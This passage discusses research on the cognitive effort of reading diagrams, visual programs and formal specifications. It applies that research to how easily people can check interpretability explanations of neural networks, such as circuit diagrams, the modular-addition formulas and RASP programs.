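Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, explain how two descriptions can contain the same information but require different amounts of work to use. They base their argument on the steps a problem-solver would need, not on an experiment with people.

In one of Larkin and Simon's examples, two weights hang from a system of ropes and three pulleys, and the task is to find the ratio of the weights. A list of statements describing the system might include "weight W1 hangs from rope Rp" and "rope Rp runs over pulley Pa". At each of the solution's seven steps, the solver has to search the list for statements with matching labels. Larkin and Simon count 138 checks in total, assuming the solver goes through the list in order. In a diagram, everything about a rope is in one place and the next fact is usually beside it, so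 the solver never has more than two neighbouring places to look.

Diagrams can also show facts that a text only implies. In a geometry problem about two lines that cross a pair of parallel lines, a solver working from statements had to derive 40 facts about points, segments, angles and triangles, and only five more through the geometric reasoning itself. Someone who draws the lines can see most of those 40 facts at once.

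A diagram saves work only if it groups together the facts a reader needs and the reader knows how to use it. The diagram of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit makes it easy to find which heads affect the name-mover heads, because the relevant arrows all end at the same place. It doesn't help a reader predict what the model will answer when both names occur twice, because the arrows don't contain that information.

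Readers of code also have to search for information. In the program for copying a string, a reader who reaches `a1` in the third line has to look back to the second to see what it stores. This is easy in a program of a few lines but laborious in one of 2,000.

### Wires instead of branches

*When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, by Green and Petre, compared how well people understand conditional logic in text and in LabVIEW, a visual programming language whose programs resemble electronic circuit diagrams. According to course slides by Arab (2017), the participants included electronics designers, who were thoroughly familiar with this kind of diagram. Green and Petre argued that the graphics were still harder to scan than the text. They also criticized advocates of visual languages for ignoring earlier evidence that visual programs can be hard to understand. *Metacognitive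 Theories of Visual Programming* concludes more narrowly from this line of research that visual languages are worse than text for at least some common programming tasks.

Scanlan also tested conditional logic, so the subject matter alone cannot explain why his flowcharts helped and the LabVIEW diagrams did not. A more likely reason is that the connecting lines mean different things. A flowchart's reader follows one path from box to box, while LabVIEW's wires carry values between parts, and the reader may have to track several at once. Circuit diagrams of neural networks are more like LabVIEW programs in this respect, so Green and Petre's results are more relevant to them.

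The blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2012) summarizes a broader analysis of visual programming by the same two researchers. They found that visual programs can easily become incomprehensible as their parts get intertwined, because readers have to remember too much at once. They considered it an advantage that visual programs can hide low-level details. A circuit diagram that shows a group of heads as one node also hides details, though a reader who wants to check the group has to look inside it.

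### Precise statements that people misjudge

An equation or program has an exact meaning, but people may still misjudge what follows from it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at particular times, such as "stay out of this area until time 10".

The 62 participants judged rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set of rules, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plans that obeyed them could lose, or no plan could obey them. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60.

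Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases, so someone who always chose that answer would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to say the rules guaranteed a win, so they were usually right when that was true and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss.

Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. People familiar with formal methods (the use of logic to specify and verify systems) did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

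This is strong evidence that a statement can be precise without people being able to check it. However, the task was harder than following a short program on one input, because participants had to consider every plan that the rules allowed. In an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, people who had already learned a related logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better, although they had only two answers to choose from. When Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found signs of the same bias towards acceptance.

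Running a RASP program by hand on the string "dac" is like judging one sequence of events. Deciding whether the program is correct for all strings is closer to the task Siu and colleagues set. A reader who sees the program work on a few strings may accept it even though it fails on others.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, rather than whether a single one is valid. The comparison of the Clock and Pizza formulas on the same network already takes this form.

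### Checking the five-frequency formula

Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition scores each candidate answer with a weighted sum of five cosines. One can estimate how hard this is to follow by its runtime operation count, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes as the number of operations a person must do mentally. A reader would have to compute five cosines for each of 113 candidates, or 565 in all, to work out a single sum.

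A reader who knows that a cosine never exceeds 1 and that 113 is prime can skip nearly all of this work. The cosines equal 1 only for the right answer, so that answer has the highest score as long as the five weights are positive.

This argument doesn't show how much higher the right answer scores than the other candidates. A graph of each candidate's total score would show this better than the formula or a table of 113 numbers. Larkin and Simon note that people readily recognize a maximum in a graph but not in a table. This graph would be a plot of the formula rather than a circuit diagram.

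But the reader has only confirmed that the formula adds correctly. The Pizza formula also adds correctly, because its extra factor changes the height of the peak but not its position. To judge whether a formula describes a particular network, the reader has to understand the fraction of variance explained, the ablations and the rival formulas. Software can repeat the measurements, but someone still has to decide whether they rule out the alternatives.

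### Checking the bracket program

The four-line program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a network for nested brackets looks easier because it contains no trigonometry. But it is somewhat harder to understand than its length suggests, because each line depends on conventions that readers have to learn. For example, they need to know that the `aggregate` in the first line gives each symbol's share of the input so far, and that a positive logit means the network allows a symbol to come next.

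New definitions may be especially hard for readers, and nearly every line of a D-RASP program defines a new variable. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict a system's response, verify a suggested response and judge whether a change to the input would make that response wrong. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did, and the pattern was similar across tasks and subjects.

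The hardest part to check is the learned function in the second line, which readers see only as a heatmap of 11 sample inputs. Colours make a broad pattern easy to recognize, but the rule for brackets can depend on very small differences. After 148 brackets, all closed, "a" and "b" each have a share of 49.7%, and one more opening bracket changes the shares to 50.0% and 49.3%. Under the rule, the network should now allow a closing bracket and no longer allow the string to end, but few readers could see such a small change as a difference in colour.

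A computer could check this much more thoroughly. Valid strings of up to 150 tokens, including BOS, can produce only 371 combinations of shares, because the number of open brackets is always between zero and four. Software could run the learned function on all of them and compare the results with the rule. A person would still have to propose the rule and make sure the code for it does what they intended.
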